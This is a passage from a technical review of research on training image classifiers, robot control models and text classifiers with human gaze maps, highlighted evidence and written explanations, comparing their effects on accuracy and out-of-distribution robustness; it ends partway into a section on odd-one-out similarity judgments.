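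Reich and Schultz therefore built a test that changes the objects. If a question's answer was "cat", they replaced the description of the cat in the model's input with that of a dog or a bird, and changed the correct answer to match. Four models with ordinary training scored between 14% and 21%. When the researchers corrected the object descriptions in the training data so that the relevant information was always present, the same models scored between 59% and 64%, without any loss term on attributions. The test edits written descriptions of objects rather than pixels, so it doesn't measure how well the models would recognize the new animals in a photo.

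More recent work does not always establish whether human-likeness itself caused the improvement. *Gaze-VLM* (2025) trained vision-language models to attend where people looked in first-person video. The share of the ten most-attended image patches that fell within the human gaze area rose from 42% to 68%, and the paper calls this alignment a key factor in the models' better performance. But HINT's agreement with human maps also rose under random guidance, so higher agreement alone cannot show why a model improved.

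*Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (Knights, 2026) did include a shuffled control, though for an image classifier rather than a vision-language model. Training on correctly matched gaze maps made the classifier's attention more human-like than training on mismatched ones, by all five measures. But it did not improve generalization, as accuracy stayed about the same as before the gaze training, both on ordinary photos and on ObjectNet, an out-of-distribution set.

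## Image and robot models trained on human attention

In visual question answering, correct information about the relevant objects helped, but maps of human attention added little. Other researchers have used such maps to train image classifiers and, more recently, video models and robots. Some of the robot experiments include controls that the first tests of HINT and SCR lacked, and in those experiments using human gaze worked better than the alternatives.

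### What the recordings measure

An eye tracker records where a person's eyes point. The eyes rest on one spot for about 200 milliseconds and then jump to the next, so a single sample may be taken mid-jump. What people look at depends on what they are doing. Someone viewing a photo without a task looks at whatever stands out, often a face or something near the center, while someone moving a cup looks ahead to the plate where it will go.

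Mouse-based methods are cheaper because they need no special equipment. SALICON, the dataset that Knights used to train an image classifier, uses mouse data in place of eye movements. In other projects, people click on the parts of an object that identify it, or draw around them. People click and draw deliberately, whereas gaze data also include glances that contributed nothing and miss whatever a person noticed in peripheral vision.

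### From a map to a loss

To turn gaze into a training signal, researchers usually spread each recorded point into a blurred spot, add up the spots from a short period, and scale the result so that it sums to 1. They then divide the image into the same patches that the model uses, often a grid of 16 by 16. This gives G_j, the share of human gaze on patch j, which they compare with S_j, the share of the model's attention on that patch:

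process loss = Σ_j G_j log(G_j / S_j)

Suppose an image has four patches, with 70% of the gaze on the first and 10% on each of the others. The loss is 0 if the model's attention is divided the same way, 0.45 if the model spreads its attention evenly, and 1.17 if it puts 70% on the second patch and 10% on each of the others.

This version mainly penalizes a model for giving little attention to places where people looked. *Gaze-VLM* swaps G and S, so its loss mainly penalizes attention to places where people did not look. Both losses apply only during training, so the finished models need no eye tracker.

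### Accurate image classifiers had become less human

*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) compared 84 image classifiers with people. Its main source of human data was ClickMe, a game in which a player selects the parts of a photo that matter for recognizing the object while a neural network tries to name the object from those parts alone. The resulting maps cover 196,499 ImageNet photos. They record which parts people think will help a network, which may differ from the parts people use themselves.

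The researchers measured the rank correlation between each classifier's gradients and the human maps, then divided it by 0.66, the correlation between the maps of two groups of people. A score of 100% means a classifier's gradients match the human maps as well as the two groups' maps match each other.

DenseNet121 had the best score, 38%. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, agreement with human maps fell as accuracy rose. The most accurate, ConvNeXt, classified 85.8% of photos correctly but scored only 22%, about the same as a network with 63% accuracy. Only 42 of the 84 networks matched individual human maps better than the average of all the maps did, and that average mostly highlights the center of the picture.

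Critics of human guidance would expect this, since the networks improved by moving away from human strategies. But ImageNet has its own shortcuts, and Fel and colleagues think it equally likely that the newer networks learned to exploit them. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photos cannot show which explanation is right.

They then trained four networks with a loss they call the neural harmonizer:

loss = task loss + λ₁ Σ_i ‖z(P_i(g))⁺ − z(P_i(φ))⁺‖ + λ₂ Σ_k θ_k²

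Here φ is the human map and g is the network's gradient map. P_i blurs and shrinks a map to the i-th of several sizes, so the two maps have to agree in broad outline and in detail. The function z rescales a map to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the plus sign keeps only the above-average parts. The comparison therefore depends on where the gradients are largest, not on their overall size.

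For a vision transformer (ViT), a Transformer that takes image patches as input, agreement with people rose from 28.7% to 72.6% and accuracy rose by 4%. Two older networks made similar gains, and a fourth became more human-like with almost no change in accuracy, so the trade-off across the 84 networks is avoidable. Fel and colleagues checked that their training recipe without the new loss reproduced the published accuracy of the two older networks. The recipe therefore does not explain those networks' gains, but the ViT's gain is less certain.

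All these accuracy figures come from ordinary ImageNet photos, so they don't measure OOD accuracy. The closest thing to a shifted test was an experiment in which 199 people had 550 milliseconds to decide whether a picture contained an animal. Each picture revealed between 1% and 100% of the important pixels against a scrambled background. As more pixels appeared, the harmonized ViT's accuracy rose much as people's did, although it hadn't been trained to do this. This similarity is evidence against pure surface mimicry because it appears in the network's decisions rather than its gradients. But the researchers rescaled the scores to compare the shapes of the curves, so the test does not measure robustness. They also compared harmonized networks only with networks trained on labels alone, so any map that covered the object might have worked as well.

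### Human-like attention with unchanged answers

The classifier that Knights trained on human attention maps, also a ViT, kept about the same accuracy, partly because of how the experiment was designed. Knights trained on 10,000 images and updated only the self-attention weights, about a third of the network. One loss moved the attention toward the human maps, while another penalized changes to the network's summary of the image, which determines its answers. The experiment shows that attention can become more human-like without reducing accuracy, but it left little room for accuracy to improve.

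The tests included about 18,500 photos from ObjectNet, in which the viewpoint, rotation and background of objects vary, and 5,000 ImageNet photos with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and fog.

Before training, the ViT attended more to large objects than to small ones, whereas humans attend more to small ones. Training it on human attention maps reversed its preference, and Knights argues that such a reversal reflects a real change in the network's representations. However, Knights measured the preference in the ViT's attention maps, which the loss had trained directly. The human maps already contain the preference for small objects, so a network could acquire it by copying them.

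The same approach harmed ResNet-50, an older type of network without separate attention weights. Its ImageNet accuracy fell from 80.3% to 68.7%, and its correlation with human attention maps fell from 0.39 to 0.11. Whether training on human maps harms a network therefore depends on the network and on which parts of it the training can change.

Some studies give the model gaze as an input instead of using it in the loss. *Gaze-Guided Learning* (Li, Xue and Su, 2025) recorded the gaze of 20 people with an eye-tracking headset as they viewed all 60,000 photos in CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset. Adding the recordings to a ViT's input raised its accuracy from 81.2% to 84.2%. The researchers wanted to keep the model from learning shortcuts, but they split the photos into training and test sets at random, so any shortcut in the training photos would also work in the test. The model also received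 human gaze for every test photo, so it may have benefited from the viewer having already recognized the object.

In medicine, gaze data could give models expert knowledge. Li and colleagues cite work on chest X-rays in which aligning a network's attention with radiologists' attention improved its accuracy. Testing such a network on X-rays from a new hospital would be more demanding. Miller, Taori and colleagues found that accuracy on familiar tissue slides can be a poor predictor of accuracy on slides from a new hospital.

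### A second video dataset

*Gaze-VLM* trained five vision-language models on about 33 hours of first-person video from 80 people, taken from the Ego4D dataset. The models learned to describe what the person was doing or to predict the next two seconds. *Gaze-VLM* then tested them, without further training, on a different dataset, EGTEA+, which contains first-person cooking videos. A score of 1 would mean that a model's description had the same meaning as the reference description.

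For predictions of the future, gaze training raised the models' scores by 0.09 to 0.10 on Ego4D and by 0.05 to 0.09 on EGTEA+, the new dataset. The gain was smaller on EGTEA+ in all ten comparisons (five models on two tasks). The benefit carried over, but there is no sign that gaze training helped more on new data than on familiar data. The shift between datasets was also mild, since without gaze training OpenFlamingo, one of the five models, scored 0.653 on Ego4D and 0.650 on EGTEA+.

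The gaze-trained models had extra attention layers, so the researchers tested OpenFlamingo with similar layers but no gaze. It scored 0.670 on Ego4D, while the version with gaze scored 0.751. Training on the gaze location at a single moment, instead of combining 200 milliseconds of gaze, gave no improvement over the original model. This suggests that narrowing a model's attention is not enough by itself. Training on gaze from a different video would test that more directly.

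### Robots in changed conditions

A vision-language-action model controls a robot by converting camera images, a written instruction and the positions of the robot's joints into movements. It learns from demonstrations in which a person steers the robot. The demonstrations show which movements to make but not which object prompted them, so a model trained to pick up a cup may learn to reach for the place where the cup usually stands instead of for the cup itself.

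In *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, Pani and Yang (2026) trained such models with the attention loss described above. The demonstrations had no eye-tracking data, so Pani and Yang used a network that predicts from video where people would look. Their main test was LIBERO-Spatial, a set of ten simulated tasks that differ in the location of the object to pick up. The table gives success rates after changes that were absent from training. The last two rows come from the paper's supplement.

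| Change in the test | No gaze | Predicted gaze | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.9% | 95.5% | 9.6 |
| Lighting | 77.2% | 89.1% | 11.9 |
| Camera noise | 82.1% | 91.3% | 9.2 |
| Reworded instructions | 79.1% | 89.9% | 10.8 |
| One camera blanked out | 56.3% | 64.3% | 8.0 |

The models with gaze training did better both with and without a shift, but their advantage was about the same size in each case. Two tasks account for more than 80% of the average improvement. Success rose from 50% to 100% when the object was next to a plate and from 70% to 100% when it was on a cabinet. Gaze training made the model worse on two other tasks.

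*GazeAct* (Pani, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) used recorded human gaze instead of predicted gaze. Twenty people steered a real robot through 40 tasks while watching its camera feed on an eye-tracking screen, which produced 12,000 demonstrations. The researchers then tested each method on 18 of the tasks, 100 times per task. Half of the attempts used the familiar setup. For the rest, the researchers moved objects, changed the appearance of nearby objects or added new distractors.

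Gaze training raised average success from 55.8% to 66.8% in the familiar setup and from 40.3% to 50.3% in the changed one. The changes lowered success by 15.5 points for the unguided models and 16.5 points for the gaze-trained models. As with the first-person videos, gaze training improved overall performance without making the models noticeably less sensitive to change.

*GazeAct* also reports a rise from 57.9% to 69.6% on LIBERO-Spatial. The researchers recorded new gaze from people watching that benchmark's demonstrations and trained on it, so the result shows that the method works in a second setting but is not an OOD test of the robot models. Both scores are well below the 85.9% that Pani and Yang's unguided model reached on the same benchmark, so a low baseline may have left more room for gaze to help.

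### Real gaze against other targets

Both robot studies replaced gaze with less informative targets. A uniform target trains the model to attend equally to every patch, and a central one trains it to attend to the middle of the image. DeepGaze predicts gaze from single images, while the network that Pani and Yang used predicts it from video. The simulation figures are again for LIBERO-Spatial.

| Attention target | Simulation | Real robot, six tasks |
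|---|---|---|
| None | 85.9% | 59.5% |
| Uniform | 57.1% | 49.5% |
| Central | – | 55.5% |
| Predicted from single images | 86.3% | – |
| Predicted from video | 95.5% | 67.2% |
| Predicted from video, after tuning on human gaze | 94.8% | – |
| Recorded human gaze | – | 73.5% |

These results differ from those for HINT and SCR, where false maps worked as well as human ones. Here the uninformative targets hurt performance, and training on human gaze worked better than training on those targets or with no guidance. The harm also shows that the loss changed the robots' behavior, since a uniform target should have made no difference if the loss had only changed how the attention looked.

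The controls leave some doubt about what the models learned from gaze. A uniform target is a weak control because it trains the model to attend as much to an empty table as to the cup. Gaze recorded during a different demonstration would be a fairer control, since it would have a realistic shape but fall on the wrong things. On the real robot, predicted gaze produced a little over half the improvement that recorded gaze did. In the simulation, tuning the predictor on human recordings brought no further gain.

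Gaze helped only when the loss had a small weight (λ). On the real robot, success fell from 73.5% at λ = 0.001 to 58.0% at λ = 0.01 and 38.0% at λ = 10. In simulation, Pani and Yang also found that 0.001 worked best, and a weight of 10 cut average success across four sets of tasks to 41.6%, about half the unguided rate. Critics of human guidance would predict this, since a strong penalty stops a model from attending to useful things that people did not look at.

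An experiment in the supplement to *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* imitated human vision more literally by keeping each image sharp near the point of gaze and reducing the detail elsewhere. Success on LIBERO-Spatial fell to 78.5%, below the unguided model's rate. The researchers suspect that the model needed the lost detail, such as the shape of the table, to judge positions.

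### Gaze in training or at run time

In *Gaze Prompts* (2026), a separate research group, Zhou, Yan and colleagues, compared the attention loss with a more direct use of gaze. They recorded the gaze of people steering a two-armed robot through a virtual-reality headset, and collected 200 demonstrations for each of six tasks. They trained one model with the attention loss and another on images with a crosshair drawn where the person had looked. When the second model controlled the robot, a small network predicted where a person would look and drew the crosshair there. The table gives success rates over 50 attempts.

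| Task | No gaze | Attention loss | Crosshair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack bowls of one color | 38% | 60% | 72% |
| Stack cubes in order | 30% | 44% | 52% |
| Clear a table | 16% | 8% | 44% |
| Fold a towel | 42% | 20% | 44% |
| Put a paper roll on a spindle | 18% | 44% | 72% |
| Catch a rolling ball | 14% | 24% | 52% |
| Average | 26.3% | 33.3% | 56.0% |

The attention loss helped on four tasks but roughly halved the success rate on the two longest. Its average gain of seven points is close to what chance could produce with this many attempts. Zhou and colleagues kept the loss weight, λ, from the earlier robot work, and because the method is so sensitive to λ, another value might have done better. Even so, the result suggests that the loss is less reliable than it appeared in its inventors' studies.

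To find out how much the crosshair contributed, the researchers removed it during the bowl-stacking test. Success fell from 72% to 58%, still well above the 38% of the model trained without gaze. Training with crosshairs therefore seems to have helped the model even when they were absent from the test. A 14-point drop over 50 attempts could arise by chance, however, and the model may have done worse simply because it had always seen a crosshair and the images looked unfamiliar without one.

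These were in-distribution tests. The objects' starting positions varied between attempts, but the tasks, instructions and robot were the same as in the training data. The researchers trained each model with only one random seed. They state that their results do not establish generalization to new tasks, instructions or robots.

### Why an object mask might do as well

An object mask, which marks every pixel of the relevant object, would give the model almost the same target as gaze for many of these tasks. A person picking up a cup looks at the cup, and blurring the gaze data and dividing it into patches removes most of the information about which part they looked at.

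*GazeAct* provides indirect evidence that precise gaze positions matter little, because the robots improved even though some positions were inaccurate. The person steering the robot saw one camera view at a time, so software had to estimate the matching gaze point in the other views. In 300 frames that an annotator checked, the estimates were off by 1.36 patches on average. For 20% to 30% of the points it tried to transfer to the wrist cameras, the software found no reliable match and used the center of the image instead. Pani and colleagues did not include object masks among their alternative targets, so marking the cup and the plate might have worked as well as recording where people looked.

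Gaze should have an advantage over a mask of all the relevant objects when the important place changes during a task or does not yet contain an object. In Zhou and colleagues' table-clearing demonstrations, people's gaze typically settled near the next object 1.7 seconds before the gripper closed on it, and near its destination 0.9 seconds before the gripper let go. A mask would not show which object comes next.

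The ball-catching task shows the difference most clearly. Zhou and colleagues trained separate models with crosshairs from different sources:

| Position of the crosshair | Success |
|---|---|
| No crosshair | 14% |
| Random | 10% |
| The ball's current position | 12% |
| The ball's position about half a second later, calculated from its path | 38% |
| Predicted human gaze | 52% |

Marking the ball itself, as an object mask would, was no better than a random crosshair. People look ahead to where they will catch the ball, and that was the useful information. A simple calculation of the ball's path also gave much of the same benefit, without human data. It scored 14 points lower than human gaze, but with 50 attempts each, that difference could be due to chance. The robot saw these cues while it worked, so the test does not show how a mask would perform as a training loss.

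### Fixes that need no human maps

If gaze mainly shows a model where the relevant object is, there are other ways to provide that information. In the clothing experiments by Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, adding training images that showed only the garment helped more than using losses that pushed the model's attributions onto the garment. This method requires the garment's location but no recordings of where people look.

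For robots, the obvious alternative is more varied demonstrations. If the cup is in a different place each time, the model can't rely on a fixed position and has to find the cup. Pani and colleagues gave the guided and unguided models the same demonstrations, so their results show what gaze adds to a fixed dataset, but not whether more varied demonstrations would have helped as much. A practical advantage of gaze is that people can supply it while they demonstrate the task, with no extra work once the eye tracker is in place.

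## Text models trained on human-marked evidence

Annotators can show what matters in a text by highlighting words, without an eye tracker. As Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) recount in *What to Learn, and How*, Zaidan and colleagues used highlights in 2007 to constrain the weights of a linear classifier. Later researchers used highlights to guide gradients and attention in neural networks, generally without a significant gain in accuracy. But Joshi and colleagues point out that most of these researchers did not test on out-of-distribution data, where guidance should help most.

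### Explanations for half a million sentence pairs

Much of this work concerns natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. The standard training set, SNLI, has about 570,000 pairs. Its premises are photo captions, and crowd workers wrote the hypotheses. The workers' habits left shortcuts in the data, so a model can often guess the label without comparing the sentences' meanings. Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found that words such as "nobody" and "sleeping" predict a contradiction, while heavy word overlap predicts that the hypothesis follows.

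*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) collected human explanations of the SNLI labels. According to *NILE* (2020), a later paper that trained on the data, workers first highlighted the words that explained a label and then used them to write a sentence. In one pair, the premise describes a dog swimming and the hypothesis says that a dog is sleeping in his bed. The explanation is that a dog cannot sleep while he swims. A model could use the word "sleeping" alone as a shortcut to the label, but the explanation connects it to "swims", which gives a reason that would hold in any dataset.

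Camburu and colleagues tried two methods of training models to produce these explanations. According to *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference* (Stacey, Belinkov and Rei, 2021), neither method significantly improved accuracy on SNLI or on MNLI, another dataset for the same task.

### Guiding attention with explanations

Stacey, Belinkov and Rei used the explanations to guide attention instead. They gave each word i a target d_i. Marked words share a total of 1 equally, and the other words get 0. The loss was

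loss = task loss + (λ / H) Σ_h Σ_i (a_hi − d_i)²

Each layer of a Transformer has several attention heads, each of which computes its own attention map. Here a_hi is the attention that head h gives word i, and H is the number of guided heads. In the example, "dog", "swims" and "sleeping" occur four times in total across the two sentences, so each occurrence has a target of 0.25. The researchers guided three heads in the last layer of BERT and trained it with 25 random seeds.

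As a control, they moved the targets to random words within each sentence. In the table, SNLI-hard contains pairs that a model misclassified when it saw only the hypothesis. HANS contains pairs in which simple cues, such as word overlap, point to the wrong answer, and ANLI contains pairs that people wrote to fool models. The MNLI figures are averages over two test sets.

| Test | No guidance | Human explanations | Shuffled targets |
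|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 89.8% | 90.2% | 89.5% |
| SNLI-hard | 79.4% | 80.2% | 78.8% |
| MNLI | 72.4% | 73.3% | 71.4% |
| HANS | 56.8% | 58.4% | – |
| ANLI | 31.8% | 31.4% | – |

Unlike the random maps in visual question answering, the shuffled targets made the model perform worse than it did without guidance, so the content of the explanations mattered. Guided models also attended more to the premise, but that alone probably does not explain the gain, because shuffling the targets within each sentence left each sentence's share of the target unchanged.

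The control leaves a simpler explanation open, because shuffled targets often fall on words like "a" or on full stops, while people mostly mark content words. Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues (2025) found in *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* that about 73% of the words marked in e-SNLI were nouns, verbs or adjectives. Shuffling the targets only among nouns, verbs and adjectives would show whether it matters which of these words people chose.

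The gains are also small, and similar on familiar and unfamiliar data. Guidance removed between 3% and 4% of the unguided model's errors on each of SNLI, SNLI-hard, MNLI and HANS. It seems more likely to have made the model slightly better overall than to have stopped it from using shortcuts. With DeBERTa, a stronger model than BERT, guidance raised SNLI accuracy by only 0.1 points.

### Three kinds of unfamiliar text

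Joshi and colleagues found larger gains from explanation regularization. They tested it on other datasets, on minimally edited inputs, and on sentences built from templates to test one ability, such as handling negation or typos. Their main task was labeling reviews as positive or negative.

The next table compares three versions of the model. One had no guidance, one learned from words that people had marked in each training sentence, and one learned from general lists of emotional words. Training penalized both guided versions for the average absolute difference between their input-times-gradient attributions and the human marks.

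| Test data | No guidance | Words marked in each sentence | General word lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (in-distribution) | 94.2% | 94.1% | 94.5% |
| Amazon product reviews | 90.7% | 92.0% | 92.0% |
| Yelp restaurant reviews | 92.1% | 94.6% | 94.1% |
| Long film reviews | 89.8% | 95.5% | 95.8% |

Guidance also helped with edited film reviews. The model classified both the original and the edited version correctly for 81.5% of reviews, up from 73.9%. This test should favor models trained on human marks, because changing a review's verdict usually means changing the words that people would highlight.

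On the other datasets, the word lists worked about as well as the individual marks. The lists also contain human knowledge, but about the task in general rather than how someone read a particular review. The individual marks worked better on the template sentences, where most models trained with word lists failed more often than the unguided model.

Part of the gain may be due to chance, because Joshi and colleagues trained each version three times and the unguided model's score on the long film reviews had a standard deviation of 6.8 points. Ferreira and colleagues used 15 seeds and found a smaller gain on those reviews. They also showed that greater reliance on the marked words could not explain that smaller gain.

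In language inference, the same kind of guidance raised the F1 score on MNLI from 46.2 to 52.4. However, the unguided model was weak compared with Stacey and colleagues' unguided BERT, which reached 72% accuracy on MNLI. On edited sentence pairs, the share of fully correct sets rose only from 16.8% to 17.5%.

The best loss also depended on the task. A loss that only required marked words to rank above unmarked ones gave the highest MNLI score, 55.3, but lowered accuracy on the Yelp reviews from 92.1% to 88.0%.

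### Marks or more labels

Annotators could label new examples instead of marking evidence in old ones, and Joshi and colleagues timed both tasks. Labeling a new sentence took about 141 seconds, and highlighting the evidence in a labeled one took about 110. With 1,000 sentences already labeled, half an hour of highlighting (16 sentences) improved the model about as much as 24 hours of labeling (615 sentences).

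That comparison overstates the advantage of highlights over labels. The first new labels made the model slightly worse, perhaps because the new annotators judged sentences differently from the original annotators, so labeling took about 24 hours to show a clear benefit. On the edited reviews, 24 hours of labeling brought no improvement. After 48 hours, the share of reviews for which the model got both versions right had risen from 71.8% to 77.1% with labels, 73.4% with highlights and 78.7% with both.

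Sixteen highlighted sentences also seem too few to teach a model much about evidence. The extra loss may simply have made training more stable, which a control with random guidance could test.

### When misleading text resembles evidence

Training on human-marked evidence can make a model more accurate on ordinary text but also more easily distracted by irrelevant text. In *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2022) studied models in which one part selects sentences and a second part answers using only those sentences. Such a model should be able to ignore irrelevant text by not selecting it.

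The researchers tested this on FEVER, a dataset in which a model decides whether a passage supports or refutes a claim. They gave each test passage an extra sentence that resembled the claim but was irrelevant to it. For the claim that Jennifer Lopez was married, the sentence was "Jason Bourne was unmarried." The table averages the results from placing the sentence at the start of the passage and at the end.

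| Model | Trained on human marks | Ordinary passages | With inserted sentence | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything | No | 90.7% | 77.9% | 12.8 |
| Reads everything | Yes | 91.9% | 77.1% | 14.8 |
| Selects sentences first | No | 87.8% | 82.6% | 5.2 |
| Selects sentences first | Yes | 90.2% | 81.4% | 8.8 |

Selecting sentences first made the model more robust, but training the selection on human marks undid part of that benefit. When the inserted sentence came first in the passage, the model trained on human marks selected the real evidence more often than the model trained without them (88% vs. 66%), but it also selected the inserted sentence more often (88% vs. 56%). This explains the lost robustness, because the model trained on human marks was right in 92.4% of the cases where it selected only the real evidence and in 85.5% of those where it selected both.

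The model had apparently learned from the human marks to pick sentences that look relevant to the claim. That works on ordinary passages, where such sentences usually are relevant. The training data contained no sentences that resembled evidence without being evidence, so the model could not learn from the marks to tell such sentences from real evidence.

Chen and colleagues largely fixed the problem without further human marks. They inserted two random Wikipedia sentences into each training passage and trained the model not to select them. Accuracy with the misleading sentence present rose from 81.4% to 86.1% for the model trained on human marks and from 82.6% to 87.0% for the model trained without them. Although the Wikipedia sentences were unrelated to the claims, training on them helped the models reject misleading sentences written to resemble the claims.

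Human marks helped most when the new text contained the same kind of evidence in a different setting, such as praise in a restaurant review instead of a film review. They did not help against text designed to mislead, either here or on ANLI.

### Which marks are worth learning from

The results may be mixed partly because the marked words are not always enough to determine the answer. Carton and colleagues tested this by training a BERT model on full texts, then giving it only the words or sentences that people had marked. On MultiRC, a set of questions about short passages, its accuracy rose from 68% to 74%, so the rest of the passage had been lowering its accuracy. On FEVER accuracy stayed about the same, and on e-SNLI it fell from 90% to 74%.

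They then trained models to predict the human marks and use their predictions to answer. The best versions gained 3.1 points on MultiRC, 1.3 on FEVER and a statistically insignificant 0.4 on e-SNLI. This order fits the idea that marks help most when they contain the whole answer. However, the researchers reported the best of up to 72 versions per dataset and ran only in-distribution tests.

The standard version, which hid every unmarked word and treated all errors in the predicted marks alike, did worse than ordinary BERT on MultiRC and e-SNLI. The best versions kept the whole text visible and tagged the important parts. *Less Is Moral* (2026) describes a classifier for moral language that makes a similar compromise. The classifier blends its own attention with predicted human marks and learns during training how much weight to give each.

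On MultiRC, the advantage of seeing only the marked text disappeared once Carton and colleagues removed about 40% of it. Adding the same amount of irrelevant text did much less harm. Annotators also leave out necessary evidence. For a FEVER claim that the company Legendary Entertainment was a subsidiary of Warner Bros., the annotator did not mark the statement that refutes it, which says the company belonged to the Wanda Group.

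When Carton and colleagues trained only on marks that suffice for the answer, accuracy fell slightly on MultiRC and by about one point on FEVER and e-SNLI. They suggest that having less training data may explain the drop.

Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) ran a broader study, *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, and found no reliable way to predict which marks would help. They trained four small language models (BERT, ModernBERT, Pythia and GPT-Neo) on 14 versions of tasks from six datasets, with and without a loss that moved attention toward marked words. The loss raised average performance in 27 of the 56 combinations of model and task version. Most of the gains for BERT were consistent across three runs, but none of the gains for GPT-Neo were.

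Only the argument-recognition task included a cross-domain test, which used topics not seen in training. BERT's F1 score rose by 14% on new topics and by 1% on familiar ones, as expected if human guidance improves generalization. The other three models did not benefit on new topics. Kamp and colleagues gave both losses equal weight and kept most settings at their defaults, so tuning might have helped some of these models.

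They also measured sufficiency, the change in a model's confidence in the correct answer when it is given only the marked words. Across datasets, sufficiency did not significantly predict how much the attention loss helped. On individual examples, some models even did better when the unmarked words contributed more. This weakens Carton and colleagues' explanation, which rests on three datasets, but the two studies used different measures and training methods.

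Sufficiency scores are also hard to interpret, because a list of highlighted words is unlike anything in the training data. *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2022) found that these scores can rise misleadingly on unfamiliar data. For a model trained on Yelp reviews, the score for the words that its own attributions ranked highest rose from 0.32 on Yelp to 0.45 on short film reviews (higher is better). But the score for randomly chosen words rose more, from 0.23 to 0.41.

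### Whose marks, and under what instructions

Annotators often disagree about which words matter. On a hate-speech dataset, Kamp and colleagues compared marking every word that any annotator chose with marking only the words that all of them chose. The broader marks mostly led to larger gains. This fits Carton and colleagues' finding that missing evidence does more damage than extra words.

Both of those options discard information about how many people chose each word. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) therefore trained hate-speech classifiers on graded marks as well as yes-or-no ones. Graded marks can't be made for e-SNLI without new annotation because each training pair has only one explanation, as *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023) notes.

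The instructions given to annotators also affect what the marks mean. Nguyen and colleagues guided the attention of small recurrent networks toward human marks on three datasets. Attention matched the marks more closely on all three, but classification got worse on one, e-SNLI. They blame that dataset's instructions, which led annotators to leave words unmarked if they appeared in both sentences of a pair. A model needs those words to detect that the sentences are about the same thing.

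Stacey and colleagues may have avoided this problem by combining the highlights with words from the written explanations. When an annotator had highlighted words only in the hypothesis, the researchers used the written explanation alone, so that the target would normally cover both sentences. The combination raised accuracy on SNLI's development set by 0.57 points, compared with 0.52 for highlights alone and 0.46 for written explanations alone.

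### Training models to write explanations

Researchers can also train models to reproduce written explanations. Ross, Peters and Marasović trained models to give an answer and then explain it, which they call self-rationalization. They used six models with 140 to 774 million parameters and between 1,000 and 100,000 training pairs from e-SNLI. They also tested the models on commonsense questions.

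In language inference, training with explanations tended to make BART and GPT-2 models more robust when data were scarce. With more data, it made most models worse on test pairs in which the usual shortcuts gave the wrong answer. This may be because a model with few examples needs the extra information, while a model with many can learn the task from labels and spends part of its training on the wording of the explanations. The results were less regular for T5 models and for commonsense questions.

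The content of the explanations mattered here too. The table shows results for BART-large with 1,000 training pairs. The changes are in percentage points.

| Test | Labels only | With explanations | With shuffled explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 84.6% | +1.1 | −0.6 |
| Pairs where shortcuts mislead | 73.8% | +2.0 | −2.5 |
| Pairs edited to change the label | 71.2% | +1.8 | −2.1 |
| HANS | 50.2% | +0.4 | +0.9 |

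Accurate explanations can make poor training material. On the commonsense questions, training on explanations of why the right answer was right raised accuracy by 2.2 points, while training on explanations of why the other answers were wrong lowered it by 4.1 points. Cutting the longer explanations to the same maximum length did not eliminate the drop.

These models wrote the explanation after the answer, so the explanation could not have helped them reach it during testing. Any benefit came from how training changed their weights. Training a model to reason before it answers might have a different effect.

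Within each model family, larger models generally gained more from learning to write explanations. DeBERTa, however, gained less than BERT from attention guidance. One possible reason is that small models struggle to write good explanations, whereas attention guidance points to words that a stronger model may already use. All of this evidence comes from models much smaller than today's leading ones.

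### Explanations in prompts

Some evidence on larger models comes from prompting, which adds examples to the input without changing the model's weights. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues gave four models, including GPT-4o-mini and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, six solved examples with or without explanations. Two of the tasks had human explanations. The table shows average accuracy across the four models.

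| Explanations in the examples | Commonsense questions | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 72.4% |
| Written by people | 77.3% | 72.6% |
| Written by GPT-4o-mini | 79.9% | 70.1% |
| Written by o3-mini | 78.0% | 60.8% |

Human explanations made little difference on either task. On e-SNLI, they were clearly better than o3-mini's explanations but no better than no explanations at all. Explanations did help with some other tasks. For example, o3-mini's explanations raised accuracy at judging whether a logical expression is true from 67.1% to 91.6%, perhaps because those problems require several steps.

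The models responded to the content of the explanations. Accuracy was lower on all six tasks in the study, by 7.5 points on average, when the explanations came from a different dataset than when they matched the examples. But a model can follow an explanation in its prompt without learning anything lasting from it, so these results cannot show whether training the same models on human explanations would help them on new data.

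## Training internal representations to match human ones

Highlighted words, gaze maps and written explanations are used to supervise a model's attributions or the text it writes. Researchers can also supervise its internal representations, the lists of numbers it computes from an input and uses to produce an answer. Because the answer depends on these representations, training should be less likely to make them look human without changing how the model works. But each method constrains only some properties of the representations, and the model can still use the rest. For instance, a loss might make the representations of cows and camels more similar to each other than to those of cars, but leave in information about grass and sand that the model could use to tell the two animals apart.

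### Learning from odd-one-out judgments

In the odd-one-out task, someone who picks the leaf from pictures of a lizard, a dog and a leaf treats the lizard and the dog as the most similar pair. An image model can do the same task. Its representation of each picture is a point in a space with many dimensions, and the similarity s_ij of pictures i and j is the dot product of their representations (multiply the matching numbers and add up the results). Leaving out a scaling constant, the probability that the model treats i and j as the closest pair is

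P(i, j) = exp(s_ij) / [exp(s_ij) + exp(s_ik) + exp(s_jk)]

Suppose a model gives the lizard and the leaf a similarity of 2 because both are green, the lizard and the dog 1, and the dog and the leaf 0. Its probabilities of picking the dog, the leaf and the lizard as the odd one out are then 67%, 24% and 9%. If the target probabilities are 10%, 85% and 5%, training moves the lizard away from the leaf and toward the dog. Training on many triplets rearranges the whole representation space.

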